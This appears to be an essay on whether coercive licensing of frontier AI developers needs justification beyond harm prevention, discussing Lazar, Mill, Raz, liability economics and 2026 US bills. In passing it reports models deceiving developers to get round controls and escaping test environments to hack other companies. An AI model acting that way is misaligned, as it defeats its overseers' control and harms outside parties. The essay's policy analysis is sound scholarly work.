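# Justifying coercive regulation of AI developers: preventing harm and establishing public authority

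## What is being justified, and the two kinds of justification

Coercive regulation of AI developers is the state's use of penalties, orders or the power to stop an activity to enforce rules about building and releasing AI systems. It falls mainly on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The European Union and several US states already have rules of this kind, and members of Congress have proposed stricter ones. Supporters usually defend such rules by pointing to the harm they should prevent, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Some think a rule needs no further defence if it prevents enough harm without imposing too great a burden. Others think that even when a rule has good results, its defenders must also show what gives a particular body the right to decide for everyone else. Immanuel Kant, for instance,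 held that only public law may settle what people can do to one another.

One simple rule brings out the disagreement: a company may not release a new model until a public official has approved it.

### A rule that requires approval

The rule is coercive because the state can fine a company that ignores it, order the company to withdraw the model, or shut the service down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion treats the state's enforcement of law by force or punishment as one of the clearest cases. What exactly makes it coercion is less settled. *Coercion as enforcement* contrasts an approach based on the power to inhibit people's actions through force or threats of force with one based on pressure on the will, which any sort of threat can exert. The difference matters for rich companies. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence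 Safety Measures Act*, Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and the heaviest duties fall on firms with annual revenue above $500 million. The first fine would be less than 0.2% of such a firm's annual revenue, so the firm could pay it and carry on, which would be harder to do if the state ordered it to switch off its servers.

The official's approval is a licence, meaning official permission without which an activity is unlawful, whether or not it does harm. Much of the law on dangerous products instead requires no permission in advance and holds sellers liable afterwards. Anyone may sell a ladder, for example, but the seller can be sued if it collapses. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) quotes Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, who describe licensing as a system in which an activity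 is unlawful until the applicant has justified it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this "approval regulation" and uses the US agencies for aviation, medicines and nuclear power as its models. The aviation agency approves the design of an aircraft and separately approves the manufacture of copies.

Before deciding whether to grant a licence, the official would probably read a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes it and the official decides whether to believe it. But a licence and a safety case can each exist without the other. A company can write a safety case for its own board with no official involved, and an official could in principle grant a licence in return for a fee and a clean record.

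Licensing also involves authority, the power to place others under a duty by deciding that they have one. When an official refuses a license, the company must withhold the model because the official said so, even if its own engineers have better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes whether the state may use force to back such a refusal, whether the company has a duty to obey it, and who has the right to rule in the first place. Legitimacy, a body's moral right to rule and enforce its rules, covers much of this, but someone could accept that the state may fine the company and still doubt that the company had a duty to obey.

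### Results, and reasons other than results

An instrumental justification defends a rule or an authority by the results it brings about. For the approval rule the main result is less expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. If the possible harms are h₁, h₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, expected harm is p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Suppose a model released without review has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 2,000 people, so the expected harm is two deaths. If review halves that chance, requiring it prevents one expected death per release. But review also requires funding for the agency and delays release by months, during which patients go without the model's help. If the delay leads to two deaths, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents, so it fails by its own standard of preventing harm.

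Real rules can fail in more complicated ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* gives the example of a ban on alcohol that only drives drinking underground and adds new crime to the existing harm. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, points out that a criminal ban also deters people from lawful conduct similar to what it bans, because they fear prosecution. A developer might shelve a harmless research tool because its lawyers cannot tell whether sharing it counts as a release. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for regulating these models, argues for regulation partly because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. That is a reason to want a check before release, but it also makes it hard to tell how much harm the check prevents.

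A non-instrumental justification appeals to something other than results, such as people's standing as free and equal. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, draw the line in a nearby debate, about whether experts or affected people should choose the values that AI systems follow. If leaving the choice to experts would make inequality worse, the objection to experts is instrumental. If it would amount to domination, the objection holds whatever the consequences. (Domination, in the sense common among political philosophers, is being exposed to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if that power is never used.)

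The non-instrumental argument for the approval rule is that no private company should decide alone which risks everyone else must live with. This argument applies even to a careful company whose models have never hurt anyone. It would also count against the rule if the approving official answered to nobody, because the developer and the public would then be subject to that official's unchecked power.

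### What for, how, and by whom

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a way to sort these worries. The chapter is about automated systems that companies and governments use to shape what people may know, have and do. Lazar argues that anyone who exercises power over others must meet separate standards for what the power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. The "what" standard, substantive justification, requires good ends. The "how" standard, procedural legitimacy, requires things like consistency, reasons that those affected can understand, and a chance to contest decisions. The "who" standard, proper authority, requires that the people deciding be entitled to decide.

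Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would trace the contacts of infected people, and these seemed likely to work best alongside human contact tracers. Combining the two would have reduced privacy somewhat, since it could have created a central database of who had met whom. The apps could only work properly on most phones through a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that could not assist the human tracers. Lazar sets aside whether the companies struck the right balance between privacy and public health. Even if they did, he finds it deeply counterintuitive that they, rather than the health authorities of democracies, had the authority to make that decision.

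A similar thought experiment works for the approval rule. Imagine a model that would give amateurs real help in making a dangerous virus. In the first case, an agency refuses to approve it under a statute, using a published test and after a hearing. In the second, the same agency refuses using a secret test and allows no appeal. In the third, there is no agency, and a rival company that controls the supply of chips keeps the model off the market by threatening to cut the developer off. In all three cases, the virus is not made. But only the published test and the hearing give the developer a way to contest the decision, and the rival company has no right to make that decision. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which adopts Lazar's scheme, uses the more everyday example of bail, where Magistrate Smith may decide someone's conditions and Joe may not. Even if Joe would choose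 excellent conditions, he has no authority to set them because he is not a magistrate.

Someone who cares only about results can reasonably say that how decisions are made and who makes them matter because they improve the decisions. Appeals catch mistakes, published tests help developers plan, and officials whom voters can remove tend to take more care. This view supports nearly the same institutions as the view that procedure and authority matter in themselves, so in most ordinary cases there is no need to choose between them. They differ when an unauthorised decision-maker does as well as the authorised one, or better.

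Lazar treats the objections from freedom, equality and collective self-determination as presumptive. He allows that the good being done might override them, but he doesn't think it can fully answer them. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if people knew for certain which values were correct, that knowledge would itself justify imposing them. Democratic approaches aim to make up for the lack of such certainty, although Steingrüber and Baum see serious obstacles and suggest that purely democratic approaches may not be enough. So they see political justification as a substitute for certainty, whereas Lazar would want proper authority even from a decision-maker who was certainly right. If Steingrüber and Baum are correct, the case for public authority over AI could weaken as the science of AI risk improves, at least where the disagreement is about facts and not values.

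Lazar's subject differs somewhat from the approval rule. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) treats power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Its main examples are platforms and government agencies that use computers to govern people. The approval rule involves two relations of power, since the developer has power over a public exposed to its models and the state has power over the developer. One can ask all three of Lazar's questions about each relation, and the developer's failure to meet these standards does not excuse the state's failure to meet them.

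### Necessary, sufficient, relevant

People arguing about harm and coercion often confuse three claims. The first is that preventing harm is necessary to justify coercion, so a rule that prevents no harm is impermissible. The second is that preventing harm is sufficient, so a rule that does so needs no other justification. The third and weakest is that preventing harm is relevant, meaning that it is a good reason for a rule but other considerations may outweigh it or justify the rule without it.

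John Stuart Mill treated harm prevention as necessary, writing in *On Liberty* that power can rightfully be exercised over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. In the 1980s, Joel Feinberg made a weaker claim. He held that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, but that preventing serious offence is too, which means a law might be permissible without preventing any harm. Edwards states Feinberg's idea precisely as the claim that harm prevention is a necessary part of one set of conditions that together suffice to justify coercion, and that other sets would also suffice.

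Neither of them treated harm prevention as sufficient to justify coercion, and Edwards thinks no plausible harm principle could. Coercive regulation must also comply with the rule of law (rules that are public, clear and set out in advance), with basic rights such as privacy and free expression, and with whatever political legitimacy requires. In discussing Mill, Edwards adds that having a harm-preventing purpose cannot by itself give the state a reason to ban something, because nobody can create a reason just by adopting a purpose. At most, the purpose removes an objection to the ban. An official who blocks a model to prevent harm still needs evidence that blocking it will do some good.

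In debates about AI, people often rely on these claims without stating them. "This rule would save lives, so the state may impose it" depends on the sufficiency claim. "No model has caused a catastrophe, so the state should leave developers alone" depends on the necessity claim and on the assumption that only past harm counts. Few defenders of harm principles would accept that assumption, since the usual versions of those principles also cover conduct that risks harm.

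Harm principles can be justified instrumentally, but they need not be. Edwards sketches one argument of each kind. The "grievance" argument concerns the state's standing. It holds that the state has no right to impose a duty unless breaking it would give some other person a grievance, and that nobody has a grievance against conduct that neither harms them nor risks harming them. The "clumsiness" argument concerns results, since it is based on the damage that legal tools themselves do. Mill said that his own principle ultimately rested on utility.

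Non-instrumental theories don't have to ignore consequences either. Good ends are one of Lazar's requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, Philip Pettit calls a state just if its social order promotes freedom from domination for all citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. Whether an order promotes freedom depends partly on its consequences. Someone who holds a view like this can want the approval rule to save lives, and can oppose it if it saves none, but denies that saving lives is enough to justify it.

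### The law in December 2026

Since August 2026, European Union regulators have been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and its most developed rules come from three states. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly outside audits.

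Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* compares the three state laws. Each applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training. The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. In July only a few models exceeded the American threshold, though analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws require developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. They apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the company has its offices.

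These rules are coercive but stop short of licensing, since a developer that files its reports and keeps to its framework may release a model without official approval. *Regulating the Frontier*, which the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published in late October 2026, still describes the state laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress may go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys many federal proposals, from independent audits to a ban on superintelligence. At the start of December, one leading House bill was being reworked to override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's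 worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on the core of a federal law, or on whether it should override state standards at all.

The politicians who pass these laws mostly talk about harm. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) recounts that when Illinois enacted its statute, the House sponsor cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a water utility. Governor JB Pritzker warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people. His objection is partly to the costs and partly to who gets to impose them.

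### Two literatures

There seems to be no work specifically on whether coercive rules for AI developers need a justification beyond harm reduction, so the debate has to be assembled from two literatures that seldom overlap. The first is AI policy. *Frontier AI Regulation* is typical of it, describing severe risks to public safety and then setting out the standards and reporting duties needed to manage them. The second is the philosophy of coercive law, most of which was written before these companies existed.

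Some recent writing comes close. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture by Lazar, asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that a company achieves transparency by publishing the principles behind its models, but that this is no substitute for democratic authorisation. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea of domination to technology companies and their algorithms. All three are chiefly about the power that companies and their systems hold over the public. Whether the state has a right to coerce the companies is a further question. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is about regulation, but it uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning whether people recognise a system's power as rightful. People can be wrong in either direction about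 whether a power is morally rightful.

In *Authority and Coercion* (2004), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein describes a dominant philosophical tradition in which philosophers first ask which laws a state may make and only then whether it may enforce them with sanctions. He presents Kant's view of coercion as an alternative that readers have often misunderstood by fitting it into that tradition. Writers on AI policy also tend to follow the dominant order, settling which rules would lower the risk before they turn to enforcement.

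## Bills that would require approval before a model is released

On 3 December 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service), which comes close to the approval rule described above. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced AI models. Two rival proposals in the House would let the government stop a dangerous model without making every developer wait for permission. Sponsors will have to reintroduce all three bills when a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in January 2027.

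### What the bills would do

All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced models. They would also let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ on who does the testing and what happens if the government does nothing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, including models for internal use only. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the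 strongest of the three bills but point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

The FRONTIER Act, whose main sponsor is Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Its July version used the same training threshold as the state laws, 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a transparency report for each new model, reports of serious safety incidents, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would also check the largest developers' work. The government would license these organisations, not the models. Under the June draft that preceded the bill, a verification organisation could not itself keep a product off the market. The Washington Examiner's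 *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains that if an organisation found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

The July bill required developers to report much more than the government could act on. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four triggers for a "critical safety incident" involved no harm, including a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls. "Catastrophic risk" was much narrower. Roll Call reports that the June draft defined it as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

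Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote its own draft bill, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. The draft would reportedly let a court halt a model only above stated thresholds of harm. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he proposed independent tests, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

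The default determines what happens to models that an agency doesn't have time to review. If an agency has 30 models to review this year and enough staff for 20, the other ten stay off the market under MONITOR even if they are safe, whereas a rule that allows release unless an official objects would let them out even if they are dangerous. The default also affects who must gather the evidence. An applicant for a licence has to supply it, but a government that must persuade a court has to gather it for each model it wants to stop.

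The size of the penalty matters too, as it does in Illinois. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed banning developers from deploying a covered model, including as open source, unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme. The penalty was at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful if courts stayed near the minimum. At that rate, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would pay $365 million for a full year of defiance, less than 1% of its revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it requires no approval in advance. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that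 companies would report incidents within 15 days and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

The sponsors give both kinds of reasons that philosophers distinguish. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs mentions models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. But she also says that "no industry gets to police itself" and that Americans' safety should never depend on a company's promise. That objection would apply even to a company that kept its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other advocates in asking Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They say experience has shown that companies can't be trusted to set their own rules. This is an instrumental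 reason for letting the government decide, and a long run of good conduct by the companies would weaken it.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for deploying frontier models, and possibly for developing them, as one way to make companies comply with safety standards. They also considered voluntary self-regulation and a supervisory authority with enforcement powers. They noted that a model's capabilities are hard to predict. A check after release may be too late because, as they pointed out, it is hard to keep a deployed model from causing harm, and models can spread quickly through open release or theft.

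### Why liability may not be enough

The instrumental argument for a licence is that the market probably gives developers less reason to be careful than the possible harm warrants. Developers have some reason to be careful, because a disaster would ruin their reputation. But if someone uses a model to attack a water utility, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. Customers can leave a company whose product hurts them, but they have less reason to pay extra for a product that is safer for strangers. A developer that tests its model for three more months may also lose business to one that doesn't. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, makes a similar point from history, citing social media as a case where Congress failed by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves.

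The argument so far supports some response, but not necessarily licensing. The law already has an older remedy, letting victims sue. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without any official having to review a safety case. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after harm occurs and regulation beforehand.

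Two considerations usually favour liability over regulation. Companies tend to know more than regulators about the risks and benefits of what they do, and lawsuits cost money mainly when harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check everyone. Two others usually favour regulation. A company may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes, and it may never be sued, perhaps because the harm takes years to appear or nobody can trace it to its source.

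Frontier AI seems to fit both considerations that favour regulation. A bad enough catastrophe would cost more than any company owns, and an attacker is unlikely to reveal which model helped. The SAFE draft tries to deal with the tracing problem partly through liability, by holding developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But even the strictest liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Shavell thought that the best policy often used both liability and regulation, so he would not object in principle to combining them.

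Although courts act only after harm has occurred, the threat of damages discourages it in advance, as the threat of a speeding fine does. The common objection that liability comes too late is therefore not quite right. Liability has a different problem with irreversible harm, because money can't restore the dead and courts may therefore set damages below the real loss. If humans went extinct, there would be no court or plaintiff. A release can also be irreversible before any harm has happened, because once a company publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does), nobody can recall every copy. A regulator that has wrongly blocked a model can still approve it later, though people who needed it in the meantime will have gone without.

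### An invented example

Suppose that releasing a certain model has a 0.2% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. All the figures here are invented. The expected harm is $100 million. Licensing would cut the chance of harm by 40%, for an expected gain of $40 million, but the review and the delay would cost $50 million. So the rule fails. If the chance of harm were 0.5%, the expected gain would be $100 million and the rule would pass. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the harm that licensing would prevent if disaster were otherwise certain:

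$50 million ÷ (0.4 × $50 billion) = 0.25%

Now suppose the developer has only $10 billion in assets. In the worst case, it loses $10 billion and the victims bear the other $40 billion, so the developer bears only a fifth of the loss. The table compares what the precautions are worth to everyone with what they are worth to the developer, assuming victims always sue and win.

| Chance of harm | Expected harm | Expected gain from the precautions | Gain minus the $50 million cost | Company's own expected saving |
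|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $100 million | $40 million | −$10 million | $8 million |
| 0.25% | $125 million | $50 million | $0 | $10 million |
| 0.5% | $250 million | $100 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| 1.25% | $625 million | $250 million | $200 million | $50 million |

If the company had to pay the $50 million itself, it would have no financial reason to take these precautions until the chance of harm reached 1.25%, even though they are worth taking from 0.25%. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the company's threshold would double to 2.5%. This is the most precise form of the instrumental argument for regulation, and it doesn't depend on anyone at the company being wicked or stupid.

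It doesn't yet favour a licence over other rules, though. Suppose that mandatory incident reports and outside audits would cut the chance of harm by 30% and cost only $10 million. If the chance of harm is 0.5%, their net gain is $65 million, compared with $50 million for licensing, so licensing is the worse choice even though its benefits exceed its costs. Licensing would cut the chance of harm by 40% instead of 30%, but the extra reduction is worth the additional $40 million only if the initial chance of harm exceeds 0.8%. Compulsory insurance is another alternative, if an insurer with enough money would cover the risk. A supporter of MONITOR therefore has to show that it does better than something like FRONTIER, as well as better than nothing.

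Real numbers are much harder to find. Informed people disagree about the probability of catastrophe by far more than the gap between 0.2% and 0.5%, and the costs are also uncertain. In Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an industry economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he expects, and the estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions. It also concerns state laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of one federal licence.

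The July text of the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contained a test of this general kind, under which risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. The test compares total benefits with total risk, but doesn't consider whether one more precaution is worthwhile. On a plain reading, a model with $10 billion in benefits and $250 million in expected harm would pass with no further precautions, even if spending $1 million would remove half of the harm. The test also lets benefits to one group make up for danger to another. That may satisfy someone who cares only about the total, but people who bear the danger without sharing the benefits will probably want to know who agreed to the exchange.

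### Mill on selling poisons

The calculation assumes that the state may use force to prevent harm. Mill's harm principle supports that assumption, and it covers a definite risk of damage to others as well as actual damage. (Ripstein rejects the principle, but his objection mainly concerns conduct that harms nobody.) A licence for dangerous models would therefore have a permissible aim on Mill's view. It is less clear whether he would have favoured one, because he rejected a similar rule for poisons in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859).

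Mill argued that the state could rightly ban the manufacture and sale of poisons if people bought them only to commit murder. Since they also have innocent uses, any restriction meant for murderers falls on everyone else too. He accepted a compulsory warning label, because no buyer could want to be unaware that the substance is poisonous. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would make poisons always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to obtain for legitimate purposes.

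Mill preferred that sellers of poison keep a register. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact type and amount of poison, and the buyer's answer when asked what it was for. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Mill thought these rules would hardly hinder an honest buyer but would make it much harder to misuse the poison without detection.

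The state AI laws, with their published frameworks and incident reports, look rather like Mill's register, while MONITOR looks more like the certificate. Mill's preference for the register may not extend to the state laws, however, because AI models differ from poisons in important ways. A chemist knows what arsenic does and can print it on the label, but a developer may not know what its model can do until people have used it for months. A register deters a poisoner who expects to be caught, but does little to deter a foreign government or someone who plans to die in the attack. It also does nothing to prevent harm that a model causes without anyone intending it. And if a model has open weights, no seller can keep the register after the first download.

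Mill's complaint about cost is also weaker here. He objected to requiring a certificate for every purchase, whereas a model licence would require one approval before release, after which millions of people could use the model without further paperwork. They would still have to wait for the model, and would never get it if the regulator refused.

Mill regarded trade as a social act, which society may in principle regulate, so a licensing rule would not invade developers' own freedom in his sense, though they sometimes speak as if it did. He objected to restrictions on selling poisons because they infringed the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. By the same reasoning, the person with a complaint against MONITOR would be the researcher or patient who wanted the model, and the company's lost revenue would count as a cost like any other. But Mill also thought governments much more likely to abuse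 the power to prevent crimes than the power to punish them, since almost any legitimate freedom can make some crime easier. That worry still applies, because nearly everything a capable model does well could help a criminal somewhere. An official with a general duty to prevent misuse could find a reason to refuse almost any model, so on Mill's reasoning the statute would need to state the grounds for refusal narrowly.

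### Raz on who may decide

Neither the expected-harm calculation nor the harm principle explains why a company should treat an agency's refusal as binding when its own engineers disagree. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an explanation, the service conception of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that the normal way to show that one party has authority over another is to show that the second will probably follow the reasons that already apply to it better by obeying the first than by judging for itself. A developer already has strong reasons not to endanger people. If it would act on those reasons more reliably by obeying the agency, the agency has authority over it on this matter.

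This account is instrumental, but it also explains how a directive can bind, which a promise of good results would not. Raz thought that a legitimate directive should be based on the reasons that apply to its subjects and should replace those reasons in their deliberation. When the agency refuses a licence, the company shouldn't weigh the refusal against its own pros and cons, because that would bring back the mistakes that deferring was supposed to avoid. Even a mistaken refusal can therefore bind the company, as long as deferring works better overall.

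Frontier developers are an awkward case for this theory because they usually know more about their models than the government does. Raz accepted that authority can vary from person to person, and suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. A large AI company could make the same argument about the safety of its own models.

But knowing more doesn't always mean deciding better. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model has a motive to read ambiguous tests as good news, and it may fear that a rival will release first. One of Raz's reasons for deferring to an authority was that it might have a steadier will, less open to bias. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that ten out of 100 models are dangerous. Left to itself, a company releases four of the dangerous ones and all 90 of the safe ones. An agency with worse information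 but no stake in the sales would let through only one dangerous model, but it would also block nine safe ones. Obeying the agency would therefore prevent three dangerous releases and nine safe ones. So the company does better by obeying if a dangerous release is more than three times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe model, which is surely true of anything near a catastrophe.

The answer would be different for a routine model with modest risks, or for an agency whose tests hardly worked. It could also differ between companies. A developer with unusually careful managers and little commercial pressure might do better on its own, and on Raz's theory it would then have no duty to defer on this ground. Every developer will be tempted to think it is the exception. Raz can reply that the test is how well a company would actually act, not how well it thinks it would, but someone still has to determine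 that. The state might also be justified in fining an exceptional company that had no duty to obey, because the public needs protection from the others and the agency can't reliably tell them apart.

A deeper objection to Raz is that someone doesn't seem to gain a right to demand your obedience just because you would do better by following their instructions. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial expert. You may save more for retirement if you do exactly as the expert says, but you don't wrong the expert when you buy the wrong fund. Similarly, a rival laboratory might have better evaluators than the government, and a developer might make fewer mistakes by following the laboratory's instructions, but few people would conclude that the laboratory had authority over the developer.

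Raz's partial reply is that political authority has to coordinate many people at once, which only a body with effective power can do. A single company may be willing to delay a release if its competitors do the same, and an agency can make them all wait, while a rival laboratory can't. This explains why the agency has authority now, but it seems to make the laboratory's lack of authority depend on its present weakness. If the laboratory controlled the supply of chips, like the rival company in the earlier thought experiment, and used that control well, the reply would no longer rule out its having authority.

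### Capture and mistakes

This section has so far treated the agency as impartial, but economists have long doubted that regulators stay that way. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Licensing is an obvious candidate for capture because it keeps newcomers out. A $50 million review would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up that has raised $100 million half its funds. This makes Altman's 2023 request for licensing look less public-spirited, though a rule that benefits a company can also be a good one.

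The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. FRONTIER's threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts some of them. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the Act applies only if the system also earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. These exemptions protect a company while it is small, but they don't help one that is about to become a serious competitor. They also weaken safety, because a model that costs less than $100 million to train might still be dangerous. On the expected-harm view, the right threshold depends on how much danger the models below it pose, which changes as training becomes cheaper.

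Incumbents can also capture a regulator by making it lenient. Hashim objects that Anthropic's leaked draft asked for too little regulation, which he reads as the company's business interests winning out over its safety concerns. The Commerce Department, which would house the new regulator under all three bills, gives some grounds for concern. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his handling of a suspected chip-smuggling case. The investigation does not establish that they did, and a department spokesman said that it had followed proper procedure. Still, the SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary the power to block a model, so its supporters have reason to add published criteria and judicial review. As a safeguard, the July version of FRONTIER required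 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the private checkers remained independent of the AI industry.

Regulators can also make honest mistakes, and the science of AI may be too immature to prevent them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to one proposed federal framework because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that favours mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. In the invented example, if the agency's tests cut the chance of harm by 10% instead of 40%, the initial chance would have to be at least 1% for the licence to be worth its cost.

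Regulators are also likely to be too cautious. Medicine is the standard example. An official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain it to Congress, while hardly anyone notices the patients who would have benefited from a drug that came too late. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the stricter American drug law of 1962 had sharply reduced the number of new medicines, and that this harmed patients more than the added protection helped them. Other researchers have disputed how much of the decline was due to the law.

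Defenders of licensing can answer that the agency only has to do better than the company would have done, and that a company with no reliable test for a dangerous capability can't show that its model is safe either. But this uncertainty is a reason to wait only if the probability of serious harm is high enough. If it is very low, blocking every model that nobody can fully test would mean giving up large benefits for little safety. A statute could reduce these losses by setting a deadline for each decision and requiring the agency to give reasons that a court can review. It could also allow release to a few thousand users first, so that the agency could learn from that before deciding on a wider release.

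## Releasing a harmless model without a licence

Suppose Congress has passed a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, and a developer releases a large model without applying for a licence. The model is safe. It can't help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer, even if someone alters it. Thousands of people use it for months without trouble. The regulator finds out and fines the company $100 million, although it would have approved the model if the company had applied. What could justify the fine?

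Lawyers would call the unlicensed release *malum prohibitum*, meaning wrong because the law forbids it, whereas murder would be wrong without any law. Driving without a licence is another example, since even a good driver commits the offence if she never took the test. Real unlicensed releases would nearly always carry some risk, and imposing a risk on people may wrong them even if no harm follows. The example of the harmless model leaves risk out to see whether anything else could justify the penalty.

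### Why the rule covers safe models

A law that required licences only for dangerous models would leave each developer to decide whether it needed one, which is the decision a licensing law takes away from developers. Edwards describes a similar problem with speed limits. An expert driver on a deserted road endangers nobody by speeding, but if the law banned only dangerous driving, novices who think they are experts would keep speeding. A fixed limit is easier to apply, because even an overconfident novice can see that 50 miles an hour is more than 30. Likewise, a developer may misjudge whether its model is safe, but it knows whether it has a licence.

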